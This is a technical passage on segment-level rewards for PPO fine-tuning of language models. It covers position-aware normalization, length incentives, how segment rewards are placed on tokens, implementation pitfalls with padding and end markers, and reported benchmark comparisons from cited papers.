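| that lifts dough. | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.50 |

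The opening and the ending both have a raw score of 0.70, which is good for an opening but poor for an ending, so their rewards have opposite signs. The later steps start from the segment rewards rounded to 0.5, 1.0 and −0.5.

The example also reproduces the trouble with greetings. With global statistics of 0.75 and 0.60, the whole answer earns 0.85. Without "Well," it earns 0.93, so PPO would favor dropping the word. With position-aware normalization, the whole answer earns 1.01 and the version without "Well," earns 0.83, because the opening no longer contributes its above-average reward. (This assumes that the other raw scores stay the same.)

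### The normalizer mattered more than the segments

Yin and colleagues compared four options on Phi3-mini Instruct: leaving the scores unnormalized, normalizing with the global statistics, normalizing every segment with the mean and standard deviation of last segments, and using the regression. The AlpacaEval win rates in the table are length-controlled.

| Normalizer | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Reply length (characters) | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score |
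|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.64% | 2,446 | 29.9% | 7.25 |
| Global statistics | 17.34% | 2,420 | 31.3% | 7.14 |
| Last-segment statistics | 20.30% | 2,551 | 29.2% | 7.10 |
| Regression on position | 31.05% | 2,257 | 34.0% | 7.65 |

Arena-Hard has 500 difficult user questions, and MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations graded by a language model. The regression came first on all three benchmarks and gave the shortest replies.

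The most striking margin is on AlpacaEval, where the regression beat the next best normalizer by 10.75 points. Segment rewards with the regression beat a single response-level reward by only 4.00 points (31.05% to 27.05%), and with any of the other three normalizers they did much worse than the single reward. Those three normalizers also left the MT-Bench score below the 7.33 that the starting model scored before training. They did less damage on Arena-Hard, where the policy trained with global statistics tied with the single-reward policy at 31.3%.

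AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the standard error of a win rate in this range is about 1.5 points. The regression's lead is far larger than that, but the order of the other three variants is uncertain and changes from one benchmark to the next. The paper reports one result per variant, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

Reward size alone probably doesn't explain the lead. Running without normalization changes how large the rewards are relative to β, but the global and last-segment variants also standardize the scores, and they did no better. The ablation doesn't show whether the position-aware mean or the position-aware standard deviation helped, because it includes no policy trained with only one of them and a single value for the other.

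### Centring charges for every segment

The paper does not discuss a side effect of centring. Subtracting a positive constant from every segment's reward lowers the total reward of a long response more than that of a short one, whereas subtracting it from a single response-level reward lowers every total equally. *Reward Centering* (2024) warns of this length effect in problems that have an end. In its example, an agent on a grid gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. If we subtract the average reward of −1, every step earns zero and a shorter route no longer earns more than a longer one.

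For position-aware normalization, we can derive the total subtracted from a response before scaling:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{Mean}(t/T) = w_\mu\,(\ln T! - T \ln T) + b_\mu T \;\approx\; (b_\mu - w_\mu)\,T + \frac{w_\mu}{2} \ln(2\pi T)$$

The approximation is Stirling's formula for the factorial. For the bread answer, the exact total is 2.25 and the approximation gives 2.23. The logarithmic term grows slowly, so in a long response each further segment adds about $b_\mu - w_\mu$ to the total subtracted, or 0.5 with the invented coefficients.

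Subtracting $b_\mu$ cancels the arbitrary constant in scores fitted to an average, because if every score rises by some amount, $b_\mu$ rises by the same amount. The calibration set then determines the zero point, so a segment gets a positive reward if it scores above what is typical for its position in that set.

Normalization therefore removes the incentive to change length only when the policy's segments score about the same as the calibration set's. If training raises scores above that level, a longer response again gets a higher total reward than a shorter one of the same average quality. A policy that starts below that level can raise its total by writing less.

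The ablation gives only weak support for this account. Replies were shortest with the regression, but all four trained policies wrote much longer replies than the starting model's 1,473 characters. Last-segment statistics gave the longest replies, although if scores rise towards the end of a response, that variant subtracts more from each segment than the regression does and should have made replies shorter. Something other than the amount subtracted must also affect length.

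A direct fix, derived here and untested, is to divide each segment reward by $T$. The response's total is then the average of its segment rewards, which is closer to what the reward model learned from preferences. The amount that centring subtracts from this average approaches the constant $b_\mu - w_\mu$ as responses get longer, so it hardly favors one length over another. However, each segment in a long response gets a weak signal.

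Scaling isn't neutral either when Std(p) varies, because it gives positions different weights. In the bread example, one raw point becomes 1/0.49 = 2.04 in the opening and 1/0.60 = 1.67 in the ending. In PPO training, a gain in the opening can therefore outweigh a somewhat larger raw loss in the ending.

### Later text changes earlier rewards

The position $p = t/T$ depends on the final number of segments, $T$, which is known only when the response is complete. PPO scores finished responses, so $p$ can be computed, but a segment's reward then depends on text written after it.

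If the bread answer gains a fourth segment with a raw score of 1.00, exactly typical for an ending, the new segment's own reward is zero. But the first three segments move from positions 0.33, 0.67 and 1.00 to 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, where typical scores are lower. Their raw scores don't change, because the reward model processes text from left to right, so their rewards rise to 0.85, 1.33 and −0.27. Adding an average segment therefore raises the response's total reward by 0.90, from 1.01 to 1.91.

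PPO credits this gain to the tokens before the fourth segment, even though the fourth segment's tokens caused it. Returns exclude earlier rewards, so the fourth segment's tokens receive only that segment's reward of zero. Over many samples, PPO would overvalue openings that usually lead to long responses, such as the announcement of a ten-point list. The critic's task is also harder, because it has to estimate the length of the response to predict the reward of the segment in progress.

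Fitting the statistics to the segment's number $t$ instead of $t/T$, with separate values for the first few segments and shared values for the rest, would avoid this. The reward would then depend only on text already written. Opening segments would still have their own statistics, but final segments would no longer have theirs, and the penalty per segment would remain.

### Very early positions need a floor

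Dividing by Std(p) becomes dangerous where the fitted line approaches zero. With $w_\sigma$ positive, it reaches zero at

$$p = e^{-b_\sigma / w_\sigma}$$

With the invented coefficients, the standard deviation reaches zero at a relative position of $e^{-6}$, about 0.0025, which only a response with more than 400 segments would reach. If $w_\sigma$ were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the zero point would be about 0.05, and the first segment of any response with 21 or more segments would fall below it. Below that point the standard deviation is negative, which is meaningless, and dividing by it reverses the sign of the reward, so a better opening segment would get a lower reward.

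Rewards can become too large well before the line for Std(p) reaches zero. If "Well," with its score of 0.70, came at the start of a 50-segment response, $p$ would be 0.02, Mean(p) would be −0.96 and Std(p) would be 0.21. This filler word would then earn more than several good sentences, with a reward of 7.9 compared with 0.51 in the three-segment answer.

A floor on the standard deviation, $\max(\text{Std}(p), \sigma_{\min})$, prevents the sign reversal but doesn't fully solve the problem, because the mean is also extrapolated. With a floor of 0.30, the opening still gets 5.5. A floor on $p$ also helps, set at the earliest position where the calibration set has plenty of scores. If that position is 0.1, the same opening gets 2.3. Clipping the normalized rewards is a further safeguard. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* suggests a loose bound, since the right one is hard to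 find in a few trials.

### Statistics that go out of date

Yin and colleagues fit the normalizer once, on responses that the policy did not write. The policy's responses may differ from these at the start, and they certainly differ after some training. As scores rise above the calibration means, the average segment reward becomes positive and the incentive to write more segments grows. If responses get longer, their opening segments fall at smaller values of $p$, which raises those segments' rewards further.

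Fitting the statistics to the starting policy's own responses, on the prompts that PPO will use, would remove the initial mismatch. Refitting during training would also keep the average segment reward near zero, which would limit the length incentive. But every refit changes the reward function, so the critic has to relearn its predictions. Refitting also hides progress, because normalized rewards can stay flat while the policy's raw scores rise. Anyone who refits should therefore log the raw scores.

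Running statistics are a continuous form of refitting. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tests a centring method based on the value function's prediction errors, but mentions a moving average of the observed rewards as a simpler alternative. That average converges to the policy's true reward rate only if the algorithm learns from the current policy's own behavior, a condition PPO nearly meets. However, the paper studies tasks that never end, where subtracting a constant from every step cannot change the best policy. In text generation, a moving average leaves the per-segment penalty in place and makes its size vary during training.

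*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains image generators and keeps a separate running mean and standard deviation of the reward for each prompt. This adjusts for how hard each prompt is, much as a value function does. But it needs many samples of the same prompt, and Yin and colleagues sample one response per prompt and pass through the prompts at most twice.

### Scaling without centring

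The simplest way to avoid an unplanned per-segment penalty is to divide all segment scores by one standard deviation and subtract nothing. This preserves the relative value of different responses, except that it changes the weight of the KL penalty relative to the scores. It also preserves length incentives, including any that come from an arbitrary zero in the reward model. This option is therefore reasonable for prefix differences, whose total depends only on the first and last scores, or for verdicts with a meaningful zero. For scores fitted to an average, the trainer has to choose a zero anyway, and could subtract a tuned constant $c$ from every segment as an explicit penalty. Yin and colleagues' results with global statistics suggest that one constant works badly for such scores, though they tried only the constant computed from their data.

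### Normalizing within a group of responses

GRPO and its relatives compare several responses to the same prompt, so they can normalize segment scores using statistics from that group. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, includes a version for step-level rewards. It samples 64 solutions per question, scores every reasoning step, and standardizes each score using the mean and standard deviation of all step scores in the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards from its own step through the last step.

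This corrects for differences between prompts but not between positions, and a sum of centred rewards depends on length here too. Suppose a group has three solutions: one with 2 steps that each score 0.8, one with 6 steps that each score 0.8, and one with 4 steps that each score 0.2. The pooled mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.28, so each good step has a normalized reward of 0.71. The first token of the short good solution gets an advantage of 1.41, and the first token of the long one gets 4.24, although their steps are equally good. GRPO averages the loss over a solution's tokens, which narrows the gap to average advantages of 1.06 and 2.47 if the steps are of equal length.

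*DeepSeekMath* found that step rewards worked better than outcome rewards on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek-R1 later used GRPO with outcome rewards instead, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). A theoretical result in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) suggests why outcome rewards could be enough. When responses in a group share opening text, their outcome rewards already imply a score for that text, which is the average outcome of the responses that begin with it.

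Several papers kept step rewards but changed how they normalize them. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, object to pooling rewards from all positions. Their method, SPRO, derives token rewards from the policy itself, adds them up from the start of the response, and subtracts the group's average at the same token number. The average excludes responses that have already ended. If one response outlasts all the others, its extra tokens are compared only with themselves and get a process advantage of zero. They conclude that this avoids a length bias, but it also leaves the end of an unusually long response without a process signal. SPRO's test accuracy was 12.9% higher than GRPO's and 7.2% higher than that of PRIME, an earlier method that pools all its token rewards. But SPRO and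 PRIME also get their rewards from different models, so normalization may not explain the difference between them.

Finished responses can still affect the average at later positions, which is easy to overlook in code. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and Hu, 2026) reports that its implementation computes the group statistics before masking out the padding after shorter responses. That padding carries the reward the response would get without a length penalty. In a group of correct responses, the short ones therefore raise the mean that the penalized tokens of long ones are compared with.

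Some methods still pool segment rewards across positions. *Rectifying LLM Thought from Lens of Optimization* (2025) pools them over the group for GRPO and over the whole batch for REINFORCE++, and for ReMax it uses the average segment reward of a greedily decoded response. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) standardizes step rewards over every step in the group but adds them to a separate outcome advantage. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also combines a group-normalized outcome advantage with a separate signal from step rewards. Keeping the outcome advantage separate addresses a concern raised in *VeriGate* (2026) that a learned step-level model can be biased, miscalibrated and open to reward hacking, while an automatic check of the final answer is often reliable.

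Two methods keep the total process reward from growing with the number of steps. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier algorithm by Zou and colleagues that averages a solution's step scores, mixes the average with correctness and puts the result on the last token. *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (2026) uses step scores only to redistribute the outcome advantage. It multiplies the advantage at each turn by a weight close to one, and the weights average exactly one over the response. The step scores can therefore move credit between turns but cannot change the average advantage, so extra turns add no process reward.

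These methods need several responses per prompt and a reliable outcome reward, which mathematics and software tasks can provide but open-ended conversation usually can't. A PPO trainer could sample that many responses and keep its critic, but it would use extra compute to compare responses, which the critic already does approximately. Its segment rewards would also depend on which other responses were in the group.

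## Putting each segment's reward on its last token

After normalization, the bread answer's three segments have rewards of 0.5, 1.0 and −0.5, which have to be assigned to its 12 tokens. The simplest rule puts each segment's whole reward on its last token and zero on the others. Ordinary RLHF does the same, treating the whole response as one segment. Wu and colleagues use this rule, while Yin and colleagues divide each segment's reward evenly among its tokens.

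### One formula for several reward models

Wu and colleagues' formula allows any number of reward models, each with its own way of cutting up the response. With the symbols slightly changed, the reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}[t = \tau_{k,j}]\; w_k\, R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

There are $K$ reward models, and model $k$ cuts the response into $L_k$ segments. Model $k$ gives segment $j$ the score $R_k(x, y, j)$, $w_k$ is the model's weight, and $\tau_{k,j}$ is the position of the segment's last token. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so a score counts only at its segment's last token. The last term is the usual KL penalty.

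In their question-answering system, the relevance classifier's reward (weight 0.3) goes on the last token of each sub-sentence, and the fact classifier's reward (weight 0.5) goes on the last token of each sentence. A third model, also with weight 0.3, scores the completeness of the whole response, and its reward goes on the response's last token. A sentence's last token also ends its final sub-sentence, so it receives both the relevance and fact rewards. If it also ends the response, it receives all three.

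Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a two-sentence answer to the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The first sentence is relevant but false, so its last token gets a reward of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The second is relevant and true and completes the answer, so its last token gets 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.1. If we ignore the KL penalty and discounting, the return is 0.9 for every token of the false sentence. This return is positive only because a good sentence follows, and the critic has to learn to predict that sentence's reward before the advantages can reflect that the first sentence was bad.

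When rewards are added on the same token, a positive reward from one model can offset a negative reward from another. A one-clause sentence that is irrelevant but true earns −0.3 for relevance and +0.5 for factuality, so the policy gains +0.2 by adding true padding. Wu and colleagues also trained policies with relevance weights of 0.4 and 0.2, which would change this total to +0.1 and +0.3. The average output length was 75 at weight 0.4, 99 at 0.3 and 110 at 0.2, so outputs got longer as the reward for padding increased. The fact classifier is also unreliable on such sentences, because it wasn't trained on sentences whose only error was irrelevance, repetition or incoherence.

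How much each reward model matters depends on the scale of its scores as well as its weight. The completeness score has no fixed range, and its test-set average rose only from −0.053 before reinforcement learning to 0.139 after it. At weight 0.3, that increase adds about 0.06 to the total reward, whereas changing one sentence's factual verdict from −1 to +1 adds 1.0. The small completeness reward still had an effect, since the average completeness score on the development set was 0.266 with all three models and 0.123 without the completeness model.

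### Why the last token

In the running example, the rule puts 0.5 on token 2 (the comma), 1.0 on token 8 ("gas"), −0.5 on token 12 (the full stop) and zero on the other nine tokens.

The main argument for this is that a segment's score isn't settled until the segment is complete. After "yeast eats sugar and releases", the policy could still write "gas" or "gold". Once it has chosen "gas", a reward model that reads only the text so far has everything it needs. The reward then depends only on the current state and action, as reinforcement learning normally assumes. (Position-aware normalization partly breaks this, because it uses the final number of segments.)

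The earlier tokens of the segment don't lose their credit. With γ = λ = 1, the advantage is the return minus the critic's prediction, and the return includes every later reward:

| Tokens | Text | Return without the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Well, | 0.5 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.0 |
| 3–8 | yeast eats sugar and releases gas | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 9–12 | that lifts dough. | −0.5 |

The returns for "yeast" and "gas" both include the middle segment's full reward of 1.0, though with λ below 1 the signal gets weaker for tokens further from the segment's last token.

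Putting the reward on the last token also doesn't imply that this token earned it. Often nobody knows which word did. Wu and colleagues had two people annotate the same 300 answers. The annotators rarely agreed on the exact boundaries of an error, but they agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence contained an irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, and 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error. Human labels of this kind can support a score for a segment, but they give little basis for scoring anything smaller.

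Sometimes later text determines where a segment ends. Wu and colleagues find sentences with spaCy, a text-processing library. Any sentence splitter has to determine whether the full stop in "Dr." ends a sentence, which usually depends on the words after it. A reward on that full stop would then depend on text the policy had not yet written, although such cases should be rare in ordinary prose.

### When the reward model reads ahead

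The argument for putting the reward on the last token is weaker for Wu and colleagues' classifiers, which process the whole answer before scoring any part of it. They are built on Longformer, an encoder whose output at each position depends on the text on both sides. Each segment in the input has a separator before it, and the classifier's output at that separator is its prediction for the segment. A left-to-right model could not work this way, because its output at the separator would not depend on the segment that follows.

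Because the classifiers also use the text after a segment to score it, later tokens can change an earlier segment's score, but they get no credit or blame for the change. At the earlier segment's last token, this change acts as noise, and the critic can learn only its average.

The effect was probably small here. Annotators were told to mark repetition on the later passage, not the one it repeats, and to check facts against the source passages. Most labels therefore depended only on the segment and the text before it, so a classifier trained on them should rarely change its prediction for an early segment because of later text.

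To measure the effect in such a model, one can score each response twice, once whole and once cut off after the segment being scored, and count the verdicts that change. If many do, the trainer has two options. It can use the scores from the cut-off text, which requires one encoder pass per segment and gives the encoder inputs unlike its training data. Or it can put all the segment rewards on the response's last token, so that every token's return includes every score it could have affected, but this brings back the sparse reward that segment scores were supposed to replace.

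### Matching segments to the policy's tokens

The formula requires $\tau_{k,j}$, but sentence splitters work on text, and the reward model may use a different tokenizer from the policy. Wu and colleagues' question-answering policy is a T5 model, and its reward models are Longformers, whose tokenizer splits text differently from T5's. Their toxicity classifier is an online service that takes plain text. The third word of a response may be the policy's fourth token and the reward model's sixth, so token positions can't be copied from one to the other.

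Character positions give the two a common scale:

1. Keep the token IDs that the policy sampled, decode them to text, and record the position $c_i$ at which each token $i$ ends.
2. Cut the text into segments and record the position $e_j$ at which each segment ends, leaving out any trailing space.
3. Put segment $j$'s reward on the first token that ends at or after that position:

$$\tau_j = \min\{\, i : c_i \ge e_j \,\}$$

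In the bread answer, the segments end after 5, 39 and 57 characters, so their rewards go on tokens 2, 8 and 12. A segment's trailing space matters because most tokenizers attach a space to the word after it. If the splitter returned "Well, " with its space, the first segment would end at character 6, and the rule would put its reward on "yeast".

One token can contain the ends of two segments, and several reward models can assign reward to the same token, so the code has to sum the rewards at each position instead of overwriting them. Re-encoding the decoded text is risky because the resulting tokens may differ from the ones the policy generated. An emoji can take several tokens, none of which decodes to a character alone, so counting bytes is safer than counting characters.

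The trainer has to do this only once per response. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that PPO implementations compute the token rewards when they sample the responses and keep them fixed while they reuse the batch.

A left-to-right reward model needs the same lookup on its own tokens, to find where to read each score. Reading the score even one token early gives a different value. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of OpenAI's work on summarization, gives the example of a summary ending in "leave me alone?". The reward model's output was −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end marker. Only the last is a valid score, because the training loss applied only there. A segment-level model has valid scores at more positions, but its outputs between them may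 be just as meaningless.

With difference rewards, reading a score at the wrong position gives two segments the wrong reward. If the score at the boundary between them is 0.4 too high, the first segment's reward is 0.4 too high and the second's is 0.4 too low. The total doesn't change, so checking it won't reveal the mistake.

### Padding, end markers and off-by-one errors

Trainers process responses in rectangular batches and fill the empty places with padding. Huang and colleagues pad prompts on the left, so that all responses start in the same column, and responses on the right. Suppose the six-token bread prompt has two padding tokens in front of it and the answer has an end marker after it. The positions are then:

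| Token | Number in response, from 1 | Index in response, from 0 | Column in full sequence, from 0 | Column of the output that predicted it | Segment reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "," | 2 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.5 |
| "gas" | 8 | 7 | 15 | 14 | 1.0 |
| "." | 12 | 11 | 19 | 18 | −0.5 |
| end marker | 13 | 12 | 20 | 19 | 0 |
| first padding | 14 | 13 | 21 | none | masked |

The fifth column is one less than the fourth because a language model's output at each position predicts the next token. Code that mixes up any two of these columns puts rewards in the wrong place without raising an error.

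Misplacing a segment's reward by one token can reverse the sign of a return. If the middle segment's 1.0 is one token late, on "that", the return for "that" becomes 0.5 instead of −0.5, so "that" gets credit for the previous segment. If the reward is one token early, on "releases", the return for "gas" falls from 0.5 to −0.5, so "gas" loses credit for its own segment.

Huang and colleagues find the end marker by taking the position just before the first padding token. This fails if the same token is used for padding and as the end marker, which is common. The search then treats the end marker as the first padding token and returns the full stop before it. They also advise against sharing the token because supervised fine-tuning would ignore the end marker as padding, and the model would not learn to stop.

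Putting the last segment's reward on the end marker distorts the decision to stop. Suppose the policy has just written "that lifts dough." and this segment's reward is −0.5. The reward goes on the end marker if the response stops there, or on the full stop if the response continues. Stopping then appears to reduce the total reward by 0.5 and continuing doesn't, although the segment reduces it by 0.5 either way. The policy would learn to keep writing after a weak sentence and to stop after a strong one. Keeping the reward on the full stop avoids this. A reward for the whole response, such as Wu and colleagues' completeness score, belongs on the end marker because it depends on the response being finished.

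The rewards on the other tokens must also stay at zero. Huang and colleagues describe an optional step, reward whitening, that subtracts the mean of all token rewards, divides by their standard deviation and adds the mean back. This turns a zero into $\mu(1 - 1/\sigma)$. For the bread answer without the KL penalty, μ is 0.083 and σ is 0.34, so each of the nine zero-reward tokens gets −0.16, an unintended penalty on length. Huang and colleagues found that whitening made summaries shorter, as this arithmetic predicts when the mean is positive and the standard deviation is below 1. Scaling the segment scores before placing them on tokens avoids the problem.

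### Segments cut off by the length limit

A response that reaches the maximum length usually stops in the middle of a segment. With a limit of 10 tokens, the bread answer would end with "that lifts". The trainer can score this fragment and put the result on token 10. But a reward model trained on finished responses may have seen few fragments, so its score may be unreliable.

Giving the fragment zero is worse, because the cut-off answer would then earn 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 while the finished one earns 1.0. The policy would earn more reward by running into the length limit than by writing a weak ending.

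For whole responses, Huang and colleagues replace the score with −1 if there is no end marker. They do this because the reward model's output is undefined without the marker and because the penalty encourages concise summaries. The penalty has to be lower than the score a finished response would get. They shift their reward model so that human-written summaries score zero on average, which puts −1 below the score of a typical summary. But in one of their examples, a summary from a fine-tuned model scored −3.4 despite ending properly. If a policy's finished summaries tend to score that low, it gets more reward by never producing the end marker.

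Segment rewards weaken a fixed penalty. If −1 replaces only the fragment's reward, the cut-off bread answer earns 0.5, less than the finished answer's 1.0. But a rambling response that is cut off after 20 complete segments worth 0.2 each still earns 4.0 − 1 = 3.0. Replacing all of a cut-off response's segment rewards with −1 would prevent this, but would also remove the credit for its good segments. A penalty that grows with the number of segments would be a compromise, but it is untested.

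Cut-offs can also become much more common during training. Wu and colleagues capped answers at 200 tokens, and the policy trained without the relevance model reached an average length of 179 on the development set. If that length is in tokens, many answers must have hit the limit, and the rule for fragments would have applied to much of the batch.

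## Spreading a segment's reward across its tokens

With last-token placement, most tokens still have a reward of zero. Yin and colleagues found that segments can run to about twenty tokens, depending on the tokenizer, and expected gaps of that length to cause some of the same trouble as a single reward at the end. They therefore use an even split, which divides the segment reward equally among the segment's tokens. If segment $j$ has reward $R_j$ and $n_j$ tokens, each of its tokens gets

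$$r_i = \frac{R_j}{n_j}$$

They also tested repeated reward, which gives every token the full $R_j$. In the bread answer, the two rules give these token rewards:

| Segment | Tokens | Segment reward | Even split, per token | Repeated reward, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well, | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| yeast eats sugar and releases gas | 6 | 1.0 | 0.167 | 1.0 |
| that lifts dough. | 4 | −0.5 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
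| Whole response | 12 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

At γ = 1, the even split leaves the total reward of every response unchanged, so the best policy is the same as with last-token placement. Repetition changes the total to the sum of $n_j R_j$, which weights each segment by its length. The policy can then increase its total reward by lengthening segments with positive rewards and shortening those with negative rewards. If the middle segment became "yeast eats sugar and then releases gas" and its reward stayed at 1.0, the extra word would add 1.0 to the total. Repetition also makes the rewards larger relative to the KL penalty. If every segment had ten tokens, repeating the rewards would change the best policy in the same way as dividing β by ten.

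The size of this effect in Yin and colleagues' system is uncertain. For the entropy cutoffs that worked best, they report an average segment length of both 10 to 22 tokens and about 3 to 7 words. These figures are inconsistent, because English text usually has fewer than two tokens per word.

### Credit within a segment

All three placements follow one pattern, in which token $i$ of an $n$-token segment gets the reward $w_i R$. A return adds up the rewards from a token onward, so at γ = λ = 1 the credit that token $i$ gets from its own segment is

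$$C_i = R \sum_{k=i}^{n} w_k$$

Last-token placement sets $w_n$ to 1 and the other weights to zero. The even split sets every weight to $1/n$, and repetition sets every weight to 1. For a segment of four tokens, the credit is:

| Placement | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | R | R | R | R |
| Even split | R | 3R/4 | R/2 | R/4 |
| Repeated reward | 4R | 3R | 2R | R |

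The even split gives every token in a segment the same reward, but the returns fall steadily through the segment. Yin and colleagues write that all tokens in a segment receive the same feedback, which is true only of the rewards. The first token's return is $R$ under both the even split and last-token placement, so at λ = 1 spreading the reward gives early tokens no extra credit and reduces the credit later tokens get.

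In the bread answer, returns also include the segments that follow:

| Token | Last token | Even split | Repeated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| , | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.50 |
| yeast | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| eats | 0.50 | 0.33 | 3.00 |
| sugar | 0.50 | 0.17 | 2.00 |
| and | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| releases | 0.50 | −0.17 | 0.00 |
| gas | 0.50 | −0.33 | −1.00 |
| that | −0.50 | −0.50 | −2.00 |
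| lifts | −0.50 | −0.38 | −1.50 |
| dough | −0.50 | −0.25 | −1.00 |
| . | −0.50 | −0.13 | −0.50 |

The token "gas" completes the best segment of the answer. Its return is 0.50 when each segment's reward goes on the last token, but −0.33 when the reward is split evenly across the segment's tokens. That is lower than the −0.13 return of the full stop that completes the worst segment.

### The same objective with a biased gradient

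PPO leaves earlier rewards out of a token's return because a token normally can't change them. This is true with last-token placement, since the reward for "Well," doesn't depend on what the policy writes next. (Position-aware normalization is an exception under every placement.) The even split violates this assumption inside each segment. The shares on "yeast", "eats", "sugar", "and" and "releases" add up to 0.83 and all depend on whether the segment ends in "gas" or "gold", but the return of "gas" includes none of them.

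Yin and colleagues don't discuss this problem, but we can derive it from the policy gradient. The exact gradient multiplies $\nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid s_i)$ for each token by the sum of all rewards in the response, earlier ones included. The terms with earlier rewards average to zero if each reward depends only on the text up to its own token. An even split breaks this condition, so for token $i$ of a segment PPO drops a term that is generally not zero:

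$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid s_i)\; \frac{i-1}{n}\, R\right]$$

The even split therefore preserves the objective, but PPO no longer follows that objective's gradient. In a segment of 20 tokens, the last token gets 5% of the credit it should get for its own segment, and the average token gets 52.5%. Each token still gets full credit for later segments, so the policy update gives too little weight to the current segment relative to later ones.

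The bias can also affect segment length. Suppose the policy could end the middle segment with "carbon dioxide gas" instead of "gas", with the segment reward still 1.0 and the total reward unchanged. The sixth token, "carbon", would then get the last three of eight equal shares from its own segment, or 0.375, whereas "gas" gets the last of six, or 0.167. The even split therefore favors prolonging segments with positive rewards and ending segments with negative ones.

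One correction is to add the missing shares back to each token's return. Every token then gets $R$ from its own segment, just as it does under last-token placement.

### What the value function repairs

A return of −0.33 for "gas" doesn't necessarily mean that PPO will make "gas" less likely, because the advantage is the return minus the value function's prediction. Suppose that before the eighth token the policy is equally likely to write "gas" or "gold", that "gold" would make the segment reward −1.0, and that the last segment gets −0.5 either way. With an exact value function, the advantages are:

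| | Last token | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Return with "gas" | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| Return with "gold" | −1.50 | −0.67 |
| Value before the choice | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Advantage of "gas" | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Advantage of "gold" | −1.00 | −0.17 |

The value function corrects the sign here by removing whatever the two choices have in common, including the poor segment that follows. But it can't restore the missing shares, so the advantage of "gas" is one sixth of its correct size. Multiplying all advantages by a constant would not fix this, because the shortfall depends on a token's position in its segment.

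Splitting a segment's reward evenly can give a token's measured effect the wrong sign. Suppose the last token of a six-token segment raises that segment's reward by 0.6 but leaves less to say afterwards, which lowers later rewards by 0.2. The token improves the response by 0.4, but its measured effect is 0.6/6 − 0.2 = −0.1, so PPO will train the model to avoid it, even with a perfect critic.

An even split can help because real critics are imperfect. When λ is below 1, an early token's signal depends on the critic's predictions to account for a distant reward. For example, with a 20-token segment, λ = 0.95 and a new critic that predicts zero everywhere, last-token placement gives the first token 0.38$R$ from its segment and the last token $R$. The even split gives them 0.64$R$ and 0.05$R$. It also makes the returns of late tokens less variable, because they contain a smaller part of a noisy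 score. Whether these benefits outweigh the bias is an empirical question.

### The placement experiment

Yin and colleagues trained Phi3-mini Instruct with each placement and kept the segment reward model and the normalizer the same:

| Placement | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected | Reply length (characters) | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
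| Last token | 25.98% | 34.53% | 2,666 | 39.1% | 7.45 |
| Repeated reward | 26.34% | 23.48% | 1,795 | 23.0% | 7.42 |
| Even split | 31.05% | 34.53% | 2,257 | 34.0% | 7.65 |

The even split scored highest on length-controlled AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, and the paper's main method uses it. But last-token placement led on Arena-Hard by 5.1 points, and its score of 39.1% is higher than any Arena-Hard result in the paper's main comparison.

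Length accounts for much of this disagreement. Before the length correction, the last-token and even-split policies had equal win rates on AlpacaEval. The even split's five-point lead there comes entirely from the correction, which favors it because its replies were 15% shorter. The Arena-Hard figures have no such correction, and the last-token policy's answers were longer there too, averaging 675 tokens against 593 for the even split. Arena-Hard's style-controlled score, which Zhong and colleagues report for their own models, would have made this comparison easier to interpret.

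Neither lead is decisive, because the standard error for each policy is about 1.6 points on AlpacaEval and 2.2 on Arena-Hard, and each placement had only one reported result. Read cautiously, the results suggest that the even split gave similar quality in fewer words. The evidence against repetition is stronger, since its Arena-Hard win rate was at least 11 points below both alternatives and also below the starting model's 25.1%.

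Placing each segment's reward on its last token did slightly worse than using a single reward for the whole response on length-controlled AlpacaEval (25.98% against 27.05%), but much better on Arena-Hard (39.1% against 31.3%). So on AlpacaEval, the apparent benefit of segment rewards depends on how the trainer spreads them across tokens.

### Do zeros dilute the penalties?

Yin and colleagues attribute the differences in length to some very negative segment rewards that long texts typically contained during PPO training. These penalties train the policy to write shorter responses. They suggest that placing a segment's reward on its last token may dilute the penalties with zeros on the other tokens, that repeating the reward on every token amplifies them too much, and that splitting it evenly across the tokens scales them properly.

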